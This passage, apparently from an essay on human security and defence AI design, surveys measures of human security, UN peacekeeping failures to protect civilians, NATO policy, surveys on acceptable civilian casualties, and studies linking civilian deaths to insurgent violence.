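Some researchers answered Paris by trying to make the idea measurable. The political scientist Gary King and the health economist Christopher Murray made the most exact proposal. King and Murray (2002), in *Rethinking Human Security*, define a person's human security as the number of future years that person can expect to live outside "generalized poverty". A person is in generalized poverty if they fall below a minimum in any one of several areas of life. For each future year, the calculation multiplies the chance that the person is still alive by the chance that they are above every minimum, and then adds up the years:

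years of human security = Σₜ (chance of being alive in year t) × (chance of being above every minimum in year t, if alive)

King and Murray suggest measuring human security in five areas: income, health, education, political freedom and democracy. Their minimum income is about a dollar a day at 1985 prices. They set the minimum for health at 0.25 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), just above the usual score for paralysis from the neck down. The minimum for education is five or six years of school, and for democracy it is the right to vote in at least one free election that matters to the voter's life. To score a population, they average the results for everyone in it, so each person counts equally.

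This gives designers a common unit for death and other harms, which the targeting formulas lacked. Suppose an attack would leave 10,000 people without clean water for a month. If that put them below a minimum, they would lose 10,000 ÷ 12, or about 833, years of human security. If a typical bomb victim would otherwise have had 40 secure years ahead, the water cut would be as bad as about 21 deaths. But a month of dirty water would leave most people's health well above 0.25, in which case the measure would not count their suffering. The answer is therefore either about 21 deaths or close to zero, depending on where someone sets the minimum. King and Murray admit that any such minimum is arbitrary.

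The unit also has a worse flaw as an objective for a weapon, because it counts some deaths as no loss. Someone who will never have a vote in a free election is always below one of the minimums, so they have zero expected years of human security, and killing them loses none. Software that used the measure to estimate the harm from an attack would record no loss from bombing a city whose people had lived under a dictatorship and expected nothing else, or a village too poor ever to reach the minimum income. King and Murray designed the measure to guide development and foreign policy, where it directs attention to these people because lifting them above the minimums produces the largest gain. A designer who used it for targeting would have to count lost years of life separately, whatever their quality.

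Taylor Owen (2003), in *Measuring Human Security*, found six existing measures of human security and argued that they shared a problem: the more kinds of harm a definition includes, the harder it is to measure anything meaningful. To solve this, Owen (2004), in *Human Security*, proposed including any threat that passes a threshold of severity, whatever its cause. Five people who die of dirty water after a strike on a power station would then count the same as five people killed by the blast.

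Owen's threshold rightly includes indirect deaths, and applying it would close the gap in casualty estimates that count only deaths from the blast itself. It doesn't answer Paris's main question, because it determines which threats qualify but not which should come first. If a cholera outbreak and a militia attack both meet the threshold and only one helicopter is available, Owen's rule doesn't determine where to send it.

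The Human Security Report, which tracked trends in political violence, adopted the narrow concept of human security, leaving out hunger and disease. Its stated reason was that other annual reports already covered poverty and illness. A count of violent deaths has a clear unit and lets researchers study whether poverty leads to violence. It is also the easiest of the three measures to put into software. But it would omit the five deaths from dirty water, and a commander whose software counted only violent deaths could improve the score by cutting off a town's electricity instead of shelling it.

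### Protecting civilians before defeating the enemy

A European study group set out what an army should do when protecting people gets in the way of winning, which none of these measures covers. Mary Kaldor of the London School of Economics convened the group after Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief, asked for proposals on the EU's security capabilities. *A human security doctrine for Europe* (Albrecht, Chinkin and colleagues, 2004), known as the Barcelona report, proposed that EU security policy should aim at "protecting individuals through law-enforcement with the occasional use of force", in the words of a summary from the Council of the European Union (2004). It called for a response force of 15,000 people, at least a third of them civilians, including police officers, lawyers and aid specialists (*EU urged to revamp its security plans*, 2004).

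*A European Way of Security* (2007), the Human Security Study Group's second report, called for operations to "prioritise the protection of civilians over the defeat of an enemy". Soldiers would use force to protect individuals, create the conditions for the rule of law and arrest people who broke it.

Kaldor later went further in *Human security in future military operations* (2024), where she argues that soldiers may kill enemy fighters only if this is necessary to protect civilians. This reverses the priority in IHL, which accepts some civilian deaths in pursuit of a military objective. In the apartment block, the rockets threaten nearby troops, but under Kaldor's rule that threat alone would not allow the troops to kill the crew. The troops would also need to show that civilians depended on them, or that the crew would fire on civilians next.

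This rule would be fairly easy to add to a design like Arkin's ethical governor. A designer could replace the governor's list of obligations, one of which had to apply before the robot could fire, with a single obligation to prevent harm to civilians. The word "necessary" would be a problem, because a commander who believes that winning the war will eventually save civilians could justify almost any strike as necessary. The software would have to determine which civilians are in danger, from whom, and how soon, and reject an attack whose only benefit to them was eventual victory.

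The European version also avoided the hardest case, an invasion of Europe itself. The Human Security Study Group wrote that human security "augments and does not displace national security", which it left to the member states. Its rule of putting the protection of civilians above victory therefore applied only to missions in places such as Africa or the Balkans. Yet the group said that its six principles had no hierarchy, and two of them can easily conflict. An intervening force is supposed both to secure people's rights and to help build a legitimate local authority, so a soldier has little guidance when that authority's own police start beating a minority.

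Glasius and Kaldor (2005) argued in *A Human Security Strategy for the European Union* that their approach was also the more realistic one, because societies had become so interdependent that no country could defend its interests alone. They may be right in general, but a planner who adopted the approach only for that reason would still be putting the state first. The EU never created the proposed force, so nobody knows whether its troops would have followed the rule under fire.

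### The charge that it licensed intervention

A doctrine of using armies to protect people in any country can also give those armies a reason to fight there. Some critics of the Barcelona report called human security a new label for imperialism. Howard-Hassmann shows that human security was closely connected to intervention. Canada commissioned the 2001 report on the "responsibility to protect" as one of its human security projects. That report argued that outsiders may intervene by force when a state causes or fails to prevent large-scale loss of life, and the UN General Assembly agreed in principle in 2005.

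The Human Security Study Group replied that its approach differed from imperialism because European forces would act within international law and alongside other organisations, and would use force to protect people rather than to defeat an opponent. This is a good answer to the fear that one state will invade another on a pretext, but a weaker one to the fear that a lawful mission will expand. In 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown the government.

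Whatever one thinks of that war, it suggests that a person-first objective needs a separate rule about authority. Software may correctly predict a massacre across a border, and the prediction may give a government a reason to act, but it shouldn't also count as permission. The designer can separate the prediction from the permission by fixing where and against whom the system may recommend force, and by letting only people with the legal authority to do so change those limits.

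### UN peacekeepers and the use of force

UN peacekeeping is the closest thing to a real trial of "protect civilians first". By 2014 the Security Council had told 13 missions to protect civilians and authorised them to use force, including deadly force, as a last resort. UN evaluators concluded that these mandates legally required missions to act, within their capabilities, when people in their area were under attack or about to be.

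*Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services, covered eight of these missions. It drew on 170 interviews and on the Secretary-General's reports to the Security Council from 2010 to 2013, which described 507 incidents involving civilians. Missions reported an immediate military or political response to 101 of them, or 20 percent. The rate was 68 percent in Abyei, a small territory claimed by both Sudan and South Sudan, and below 10 percent in South Sudan and Haiti. No mission reported taking any action during the ten deadliest attacks, which killed more than 2,200 people. Only three missions said they had ever fired with lethal intent.

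These figures overstate the failure somewhat. In most cases no peacekeepers were present, and some places were too remote to reach in time. Attacks that patrols prevented aren't among the 507. In December 2011, for example, about 8,000 armed men approached the town of Pibor in South Sudan, and the mission helped the national army deter them by moving armoured vehicles into position. According to Rappler, Hervé Ladsous, who led UN peacekeeping, objected that the evaluators should have stressed political solutions and the role of host governments. But the evaluators found that troops on the spot almost never used force, even as a last resort.

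Missions blamed their inaction on a lack of troops, aircraft and firepower. A factsheet from the International Peace Institute (2020) reports that later UN findings challenged this explanation. The 2014 evaluation had already identified other causes. Governments that lent troops sometimes forbade them to take risks, in writing or otherwise, and commanders in the field phoned their capitals before obeying the mission's orders. Missions didn't report refused orders to the Security Council, because officers wanted to keep good relations with the contingents. Troops feared a court martial if they used too much force, but nobody punished them for doing nothing.

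Responsibility for protecting civilians in UN peacekeeping missions was split among so many parties that, in effect, nobody held it. The host government had the primary duty to protect its people, the Security Council wrote the mandate, the UN ran the mission, and the governments that sent troops could veto the UN's orders. In late 2012 the rebel group M23 captured the Congolese city of Goma while UN troops were there. UN leaders said the troops could fight only in support of the Congolese army, which had fled. The leaders chose not to rely on the mission's own mandate to protect civilians.

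The best evidence that a mandate's wording matters came later, from the mission in Congo. In 2013 the Security Council gave it a new brigade and authorised "targeted offensive operations" in place of the usual "all necessary means". Robust operations followed, and M23 surrendered that year, though it later rearmed and took Goma again in January 2025. The evaluators thought the clarity of the mandate was probably the most important influence on whether a mission would use force. But the new brigade had other advantages, including governments willing to let it fight, so the wording may be only part of the explanation.

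Elsewhere, the UN had made its instructions less clear by broadening them. "Protection of civilians" had come to cover most of what missions did, and several people told the evaluators they wanted a narrower definition. A 2017 review found that non-response was still a central problem, according to the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Inspection of the performance of missions' operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018).

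A common hope is that AI will save lives through better forecasts. Chatham House argued that people trying to improve human security often can't foresee threats, plan a response or carry it out quickly, and that AI could help with all three. Some UN warning systems failed at critical moments, so better ones would be worth having. But a separate International Peace Institute report on accountability (2020) describes missions that failed to act although they knew of the danger, had adequate warning or were close by. More accurate alerts would not have led commanders to act while they were waiting for permission from their capitals.

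A test can also easily give an AI system the same incentives the peacekeepers had. If evaluators score a system only on the civilians it harms, a system that never recommends anything gets a perfect score. Evaluators who want it to protect people should include scenarios in which a militia is about to attack a village, and count the deaths the system could have prevented. They should also include cases where intervening would make things worse, such as a firefight in a crowded market, or the system will learn to use force more often. Someone also has to be answerable for each alert. A system could send every warning to a named officer and record what that officer did and when, including if the officer did nothing.

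Coalitions that share a protective system need to watch for governments overriding its agreed objective, as they can when troops call their capitals for approval before following a coalition order. If each country can change the system's settings for its own troops, the agreed objective may not apply to any of them.

### British and NATO policy

Britain had a human security policy for its armed forces before NATO did. According to *An Evidence-Based Framework for NATO's Human Security Approach* (Gilder and Linsdell, 2026), the British policy starts from the UN's seven kinds of security, adds information security as an eighth, and includes Britain's commitments on women, peace and security.

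A list of eight factors is useful to a planner who might otherwise consider only casualties, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between the factors. Suppose British forces could jam a phone network that a militia uses to organise attacks on a town. Jamming would improve the townspeople's personal security but harm their information security, and someone who couldn't phone an ambulance might die. Software could use the list to flag both effects, but it would need a further rule to recommend whether to jam.

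NATO adopted its own version of human security at its 2022 Madrid summit. NATO's *Human Security Approach and Guiding Principles* says that the alliance takes its approach from the UN's and aims to prevent and respond to "risks and threats to all people". It limits the work to five topics: protecting civilians, sexual violence in conflict, human trafficking, children in armed conflict, and cultural property. NATO already had policies or guidelines on all five, some of them for a decade or more. Hunger, disease, poverty and pollution, four of the UN's seven headings, are not separate topics.

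Narrowing human security made some sense, because armies know more about avoiding damage to museums than about ending poverty. It also gave staff definite tasks. But it turned human security into a name for things NATO was already doing, and NATO justified human security partly by its contribution to "operational effectiveness".

The Civil-Military Cooperation Centre of Excellence in The Hague, which advises on NATO doctrine, has since made that justification part of a definition. Its factsheet *Military contribution to Human Security and its role in military operations* (2026) defines a human security effect as an improvement in civilians' safety and well-being "that contributes to the achievement of the operational objective". The centre says planners should work out which vulnerabilities they must reduce for the mission to succeed. If a planned strike would endanger a museum, for example,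 the human security adviser may recommend another way to achieve the same military aim.

Under this definition, making a village safer is not a human security effect unless it helps the operation. The centre has kept the vocabulary of human security while reversing the priority that Kaldor wanted. But the approach gets advisers into the room where officers choose targets, and an argument about mission success may persuade officers whom a moral argument would not. Protecting civilians also helps the mission more often when NATO is defending its own territory, since the civilians near the fighting are then its members' citizens and the alliance will need their homes and power stations after the war. It is least likely to help the mission abroad, in a place that the army has no further use for.

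An aim justified by its usefulness is also easy to drop. In July 2025, the legal scholar Alexander Gilder noted that the declaration from that June's NATO summit in The Hague did not mention human security, although the declarations of the previous three years had. He suggested that the United States, which was cutting its own civilian-harm office, may have withdrawn its support, or that defence spending may have taken priority. In the same period, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines, the human security coalition's best-known achievement, because they feared a Russian attack. Staff work on human security has continued, as the 2026 factsheet shows, but the leaders who would have to fund it now support it less visibly.

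Gilder and Linsdell think NATO's policy is weak partly because it relies on a UN approach that barely exists. After a General Assembly resolution in 2012, they write, the UN hardly used the term again, and different parts of NATO have filled the gap with interpretations of their own. They propose six principles:

1. follow international law
2. ask civilians what they need
3. attend to vulnerable people and build their resilience
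4. prevent harm where possible, and help people to act for themselves
5. leave room for neutral humanitarian work
6. cooperate with other organisations

The framework is described as evidence-based, but its evidence is an interpretation of the main themes in earlier writing on human security. That evidence does not include a test of whether forces that follow the principles protect more people.

The second principle is the most original reply to Paris because it lets the people in danger rank the threats they face. It draws on a 2003 report in which a UN commission said that policy should protect a "vital core" of human life, and that what belongs in that core varies from place to place. A designer could apply this by asking a district's residents what they fear most and weighting hunger, shelling or arrest accordingly. However, consultation takes time, and people living under enemy control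 may be unable to answer safely. If neighbours disagree, the designer also needs a rule for combining their answers.

The six principles don't cover what a force should do when its mission conflicts with the villagers' needs. Gilder and Linsdell, like NATO, argue that human security helps an alliance keep its freedom of manoeuvre and legitimacy. Such statements don't show whether a force that adopted the framework would protect people who were of no use to it.

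Evaluators can test whether a defence AI system puts the state or individual persons first. They could give it a hypothetical case in which the same militia threatens two villages with equal populations, and helping either would put troops at the same risk. One village is beside a road the army needs, and the other is at the end of a valley with no military value. If the system sends help only to the first village, it puts the state first, whatever its documentation says about human security.

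## Experiments and surveys on how people weigh lives in war

Developers often train AI systems to match human judgements. They could set the value of a foreign civilian's life this way, by asking people how many civilian deaths each of a set of attacks would justify and adjusting the software until it gave similar answers. This would work only if people's answers were reasonably consistent, and would be defensible only if there were some reason to think the answers were right. Researchers have collected such answers from lawyers, officers, ordinary citizens and people living under attack.

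### How many deaths experts call excessive

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Each read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

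The researchers judged the answers by three criteria: *sensitivity* (whether answers changed with the factors that ought to matter), *robustness* (whether they resisted bias) and *convergence* (whether people with the same expertise gave similar answers to the same case). The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the ordinary citizens, did well on sensitivity. But neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable convergence.

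The researchers had hoped that experts would supply the number by which to multiply an attack's military value to get the permitted number of civilian deaths. One of them, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, called this number a coefficient and told the Israel Democracy Institute, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be."

A developer could average the answers anyway, but the result would depend on who was asked. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, so a sample with more Americans would produce more permissive software. The survey was published in 2020, before the Gaza war began, and it doesn't show which army takes more care in battle, because officers answering a questionnaire have time to think and no soldiers under fire.

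People's answers also vary with their politics. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (2025), by Julia Elad-Strenger, Daniel Statman and Thomas Kessler, reports six studies with thousands of Israelis and Americans. Most described a country that had been attacked and was about to strike the enemy's military headquarters in a populated area. Participants gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. Petrova (2026) reports in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* that right-leaning participants gave higher numbers than left-leaning ones, whether the enemy was a real rival, a strategic partner or an invented country.

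The gap between left and right remained when participants judged a war between fictional countries as neutral observers, so it did not arise only because the right put its own state first. The researchers traced it mainly to how much people cared about harm and fairness to individuals, and less to group loyalty. Telling participants that their own political camp was more or less tolerant of civilian deaths changed their view of the camp but not their own answers. A government that replaced one panel of raters with another might therefore change how its software weighs lives without ever discussing how the state's claims compare with the individual's.

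People's judgements also conflict with the law when they don't know who a bystander is. *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024) describes five experiments, with 2,204 participants, about a pilot who can bomb a dangerous enemy target only by also killing a bystander. Few participants endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. The law presumes that a person of unknown status is a civilian, so the two cases should have received much the same answer. Software trained on these responses would learn to give less weight to the lives of people it couldn't identify. Even software that weighed those lives equally might encourage its users not to if it labelled a figure on the screen "unknown" instead of "presumed civilian".

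### Americans and an imaginary war with Iran

In July 2015, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran a survey experiment that asked the American public about a much larger trade-off. They wanted to recreate the choice the United States faced in 1945 without the hindsight that affects polls about Hiroshima, and they published the results in 2017 as *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*.

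The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes the mock news article that participants read. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 military personnel, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the fighting stalls after 10,000 of its soldiers have died. The president can push on to Tehran and lose 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad and deliberately kill civilians to shock Iran's government into surrender. The description of the bombing varied between groups of participants.

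| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear strike | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear strike | 2 million | 47.7% |

Participants also said whether they would approve if the president ordered the attack, even if they would have chosen otherwise. About 59 percent approved of each nuclear strike, although one killed 20 times as many people as the other.

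These numbers can be converted into the weight *w* from the worked example, the value of a foreign civilian's life relative to a life on the state's own side. Someone who only wanted to minimise the weighted loss of life would kill 100,000 civilians to save 20,000 soldiers if *w* was below 0.2, and would kill 2 million if *w* was below 0.01. If everyone had reasoned this way, almost half of Americans would have valued an Iranian civilian at less than a hundredth of an American soldier, and only about 8 percent would have used a weight between 0.01 and 0.2.

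It's more likely that many participants weren't weighing lives at all. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), support for the nuclear strike was strongly related to a belief in retribution. A large majority of those who favoured the strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. Some participants may also have assumed that an invasion would kill many Iranians too. Using such answers to estimate how participants weigh lives would produce a weight that few of them held.

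Software that followed the majority in the 100,000-death versions would also break the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. Sagan and Valentino took the majority's view as evidence that public opinion would do little to restrain a president, not as a standard to follow.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery disputed that conclusion after repeating part of the experiment. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they argue that Americans believe strongly that targeting civilians is wrong and that most would probably oppose it in a real war. In a press release from UMass Amherst, they object that the original survey forced people to choose between two terrible options. When they asked an open-ended question instead, most participants rejected both and suggested negotiating, withdrawing or bombing military targets. More than 80 percent agreed strongly or somewhat that civilians should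 never be the object of attack. Participants who were first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve of striking the city.

Carpenter and Montgomery also found the reverse effect. People who had already considered the Iran scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than people who answered the legal question first. If a developer collected judgements like these to train a model, the order of the questions could change the model.

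In a later exchange between the two pairs, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino restate their finding that Americans' "commitment to noncombatant immunity is shallow" when saving US soldiers is at stake. The two sets of results are compatible, since many Americans reject massacring civilians when they can think of alternatives, and many accept it when a president tells them there are only two choices. This is a problem for decision-support software, because an officer who would never have proposed bombing an apartment block may approve it if the screen shows only one alternative.

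The United States has since gone to war with Iran. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* reports that Americans were reluctant to put ground troops at risk and troubled by moves that would increase Iranian civilian casualties. These attitudes fit either pair's account, since a person can dislike both kinds of death and still sacrifice the foreigners if forced to choose.

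All these studies concern decisions by presidents, commanders and pilots. They don't show whether people would accept more or fewer civilian deaths from an attack that software had recommended. Someone might trust a computer's casualty estimate more than an officer's, or might find a machine's mistake harder to forgive, so a developer can't infer consent to AI targeting from approval of a human's decision.

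### What people under attack accept

The survey did not include the people who would die in Mashhad. Janina Dill, a political scientist at Oxford, has asked people in countries at war what they think about the harm they suffer. *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality* (2019) draws on her face-to-face interviews in Kabul in 2015 with 87 Afghan victims of attacks by the American-led coalition (Dill 2019, *Supplementary Information about the Collection of Interview Data*).

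Earlier researchers had argued that civilians turn against whichever side kills them. Dill found that her interviewees also made moral distinctions. Those who thought the harm was unintended and necessary tended to see the attack as more legitimate and to release the coalition from some or all of the blame. The interviews can show how people reasoned, but 87 conversations in one city can't show how common each view was in Afghanistan. Forgiving an attack afterwards also differs from agreeing to it beforehand. Survivors who want to know whether an attack was necessary can't learn that from a casualty count, and an army could answer them only if it had kept a record of the other options it considered.

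Ukrainians faced a different choice, because the deaths in question came from defending their own state. Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon surveyed 1,160 of them in July 2022 for *At any cost* (2024). They repeated the experiment between December 2024 and January 2025 with 2,580 people in the parts of the country Russia did not occupy.

*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment. Each participant saw four pairs of strategies for the war and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly and independently varied the land Ukraine would give up, its political future, how many civilians and soldiers would die, and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, so they could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a strategy.

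Participants were about 31 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it led to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv. They were about 12 points less likely to choose one that meant recognising Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian, down from 20 points in 2022. When the two strategies offered different political or territorial outcomes, each of the costs changed the likelihood by less than 6 points. Half of the participants saw a harsher version, with up to 160,000 soldiers killed in a year and a nuclear risk of up to 45 percent, but their answers were much the same.

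When both strategies led to the same political and territorial outcome, Ukrainians favoured the one with fewer deaths. But they were no more willing to accept deaths for a better outcome than for a worse one. They would have been if they were weighing losses against gains. Their choices looked more like a strict ranking, with freedom from Russian control first, territory and political independence next, and lives as the tie-breaker. In the later survey, 76 to 77 percent rejected a Russian-controlled government whenever they could, compared with 79 percent in 2022.

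Most of the people a person-first system is meant to protect would reject its advice to surrender. This is the best evidence that such a system can't simply minimise deaths, and it also supports the philosophers who answered Rodin by appealing to people's interest in governing themselves.

But roughly a quarter of participants did not always reject Russian control. Ethnic Russians and the people most affected by the war resisted concessions less. Good Authority, a political science website, describes a study of Ukrainians near the front in which those directly affected by violence were also more likely to favour saving lives. A national majority may therefore be accepting losses that fall more heavily on people who would not accept them. "At any cost" also covers only the losses that the researchers described, and choosing a number on a tablet is easier than losing a son. The ranking doesn't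 apply to foreigners either, because Ukrainians who would accept the deaths of their compatriots to stay independent haven't said how many Russian civilians they would be willing to kill.

### Fixed rules or accountable people

If two trained officers given identical facts would permit different numbers of deaths, a family's safety depends partly on who is on duty. That is a reason for a fixed rule, which would at least treat like cases alike. Some rules also avoid the need for the coefficient that the experts couldn't supply. For drone strikes outside declared war zones, the Obama administration required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed, which amounts to a cap close to zero. According to *Double Standards* (2021), a study of American strikes in Pakistan, this standard can help prevent civilian deaths, but applying it in declared war zones would expose soldiers to more danger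 by restricting air support for troops under fire.

A less strict rule would need a number, and writing that number into software would not make it correct. A wrong number could affect every strike in a war, whereas an officer with poor judgement endangers the people near that officer's own targets.

Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, sees the same disagreement as a reason to leave the decision to people who must answer for it. Since experts can't agree on the number, he wants reviewers to examine how the military reached its decision and whether it investigated the harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the proportionality experiment, also questions whether experts can offer practical guidance. It suggests an approach based on virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding.

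Accountability is limited if nobody agrees on what is excessive, because an investigator can then condemn only the extreme cases. The person who gives the order may also have little control over the harm. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which examines responsibility for civilian deaths in teams of humans and AI, draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford's argument that much of the collateral damage people mistake for accident is systemic and comes from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. Parameters in an AI system can likewise make civilian deaths more or less acceptable before any officer sees a target, and punishing the officer would not change those parameters.

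The experiment on experts suggests dividing the task between evaluators and a named official. Academics and officers largely agreed on which facts should matter but disagreed about how much harm to accept. Evaluators could therefore test software for sensitivity and robustness without a correct figure to compare it with. They could check that it permits less harm when the target matters less, and that its answer stays the same when they reword the case. Convergence would be a poor test, because copies of one program will agree even if they are all wrong. The official would have to set the limit on harm, and could be made to defend it.

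## Whether protecting civilians cost states in past wars

A strict limit on civilian deaths would be easier for officials to defend if it also helped to win the war, and many commanders have believed that it does. In January 2009, the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, told Congress that civilian casualties were "doing us enormous harm in Afghanistan", because Afghans might come to see American forces as part of the problem. If Gates's view holds for wars in general, state-first and person-first software would usually recommend the same attacks, and the choice between them would matter much less. Researchers have tested the idea in Iraq, Afghanistan and Vietnam, where the US military kept unusually detailed records.

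### Attacks on troops after civilian deaths

In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2012) studied violence in Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. They took civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit that compiles media, hospital and morgue reports, and separated killings by the US-led Coalition from killings by insurgents during attacks on Coalition or government forces. They measured insurgent violence using military records of about 169,000 attacks.

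The most violent districts had both more attacks and more civilian deaths, so comparing districts directly would show little about whether one caused the other. Condra and Shapiro instead used the element of chance in civilian deaths. Whether a stray bullet kills someone, for example, depends partly on who is standing at the window. The number of attacks in a district one week predicted the next week's number almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95), but the number of civilians killed by the Coalition was close to random from week to week (0.04).

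They grouped weeks in which districts had similar recent histories of violence, then compared insurgent attacks after the Coalition had killed more or fewer civilians. Each civilian the Coalition killed was associated with 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents the following week. A typical incident killed two people, which corresponded to about 0.9 extra attacks in an average district. The increase lasted two to five weeks.

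Killing civilians seemed to hurt the insurgents too. In districts with no dominant ethnic or religious group, a fairly large rise (one standard deviation) in the number of civilians killed by insurgents predicted about 12 percent fewer attacks on the Coalition and its allies a week later. But this estimate came from a regression on week-to-week changes, and a comparison of similar weeks found no clear effect.

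Condra and Shapiro think Coalition killings led to more attacks because civilians shared less information with the Coalition. Neighbours who see a man burying a roadside bomb can report him, but they are less likely to if the Coalition has just killed someone nearby. The pattern of attacks fits this explanation. Shootings and roadside bombs increased after Coalition killings, while rocket and mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away, did not. Shaver and Shapiro (2016) later tested the explanation in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, using newly declassified records of tips to Coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents did.

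The direction of the Coalition effect is better established than its size. The regression also showed more attacks after Coalition killings, but its estimate was about a sixtieth as large. The effect came from the more urban half of Iraq's districts, and in the other half the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

Condra, Shapiro and two colleagues studied Afghanistan in a 2010 paper, again comparing districts with similar past violence. After foreign forces killed civilians, insurgent violence rose over six weeks to six months. The paper found no such lasting effect in Iraq, and no reaction in Afghanistan to civilians killed by insurgents. Condra and Shapiro suggest that a shortage of fighters was a bigger problem for the Afghan insurgents than informers were, so angry relatives may have mattered more as recruits than as informers. However, Wright, Condra and colleagues found in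 *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* that Afghans did sometimes give security forces intelligence after insurgents had harmed civilians.

### How rounding decided which hamlets to bomb

Troops who expect trouble may use more force, so the same danger could explain both the civilian deaths and the later attacks. Condra and Shapiro found some sign of this in one of their checks, although it weakened when they dropped the weeks without a good match. Dell and Querubin (2017) avoided the problem in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* by using a quirk in a computer program from the Vietnam War.

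The program was part of the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States and South Vietnam ran from 1967 to 1973. At first, American advisers graded each hamlet from A to E on their own impressions. From July 1969, they and local officials answered 169 questions about it instead, and a mainframe computer worked out the grade in four steps:

1. The program sorted most of the answers into 19 topics. For each topic, it calculated the probability that the hamlet belonged in each of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).
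2. It gave an A five points, a B four and so on down to one for an E, and used the probabilities to calculate an average score.
3. It rounded that score to a whole number, so 4.4999 became a 4, or B, while 4.5001 became a 5, or A.
4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single grade for the hamlet.

Military planners saw only each hamlet's final grade. When they scheduled air strikes, they considered it alongside other information, such as where friendly troops were. Two almost identical hamlets could get different grades because one's score had fallen just below a rounding threshold.

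Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores from surviving computer tapes and from probability tables they found in uncatalogued military papers. Hamlets that narrowly got a B had about a 10 percent chance of coming under air or artillery fire in a given month, compared with 5 percent for those that narrowly got an A. Hamlets on either side of the lines between grades had been similar before the grading. In a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated grades but planners didn't receive them, the lines made no difference to the bombing.

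The study could then estimate how bombing affected a hamlet. The table compares no bombing with the average amount, which meant fire near inhabited areas in about a quarter of months.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a month | 16% | +9 points |
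| Village government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Children have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

The village squads consisted of local part-time fighters, so their growth suggests that residents were joining, not just that the Viet Cong had moved units around. Bombing one hamlet also did not make its neighbours safer. The figures are uncertain, and the true increase for guerrilla squads could plausibly be between about 5 and 49 points, but nearly all the results indicate that bombing helped the enemy.

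These estimates apply only to hamlets where the grade affected whether planners bombed. If planners had good intelligence about a Viet Cong headquarters, they would have bombed it whatever the grade, and those strikes may have worked better. The bombs were also inaccurate by modern standards. Half of those dropped by one common aircraft, the F-105, landed more than 447 feet from the target. Dell and Querubin think their results are most relevant when an air force speeds up its strikes but not its intelligence gathering. Software that produces targets faster than analysts can check them could put an army in that position even if every bomb hits its target.

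They also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other placed small units in villages and paid for schools and clinics. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets on the Marines' side less often, and people there thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. This is weaker evidence than the comparison based on rounding, because the two services may have differed in other ways.

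### A security score that measured government control

The Hamlet Evaluation System was an early case of software whose builders had to decide what "security" meant. According to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked for it to measure progress in the Vietnam War. It produced monthly reports on "population control" and maps of which side held each hamlet. Its questionnaire also covered schools, medical care and the local economy, but the system's purpose was to track government control of the countryside.

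That is a different question from whether residents were likely to be killed. If the Viet Cong moved freely through a hamlet and nobody was fighting there, the government had a problem, but the residents might have been fairly safe until the government's allies bombed them. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, which also uses the system's data, found that US and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the areas insurgents controlled most firmly. The people at greatest risk from those forces therefore lived in the places the system rated worst.

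The system also created a feedback loop in which a low grade led to more bombing, the bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, and a stronger Viet Cong lowered the next grade. Bombing would also have lowered a score for residents' safety, but a planner who knew that bombing was the cause would have had a reason to stop it. The system's questionnaire already collected some information about the cause, since it recorded friendly air and artillery fire near people's homes. To avoid the loop today, a designer would need to record who caused each loss of safety and how large it was.

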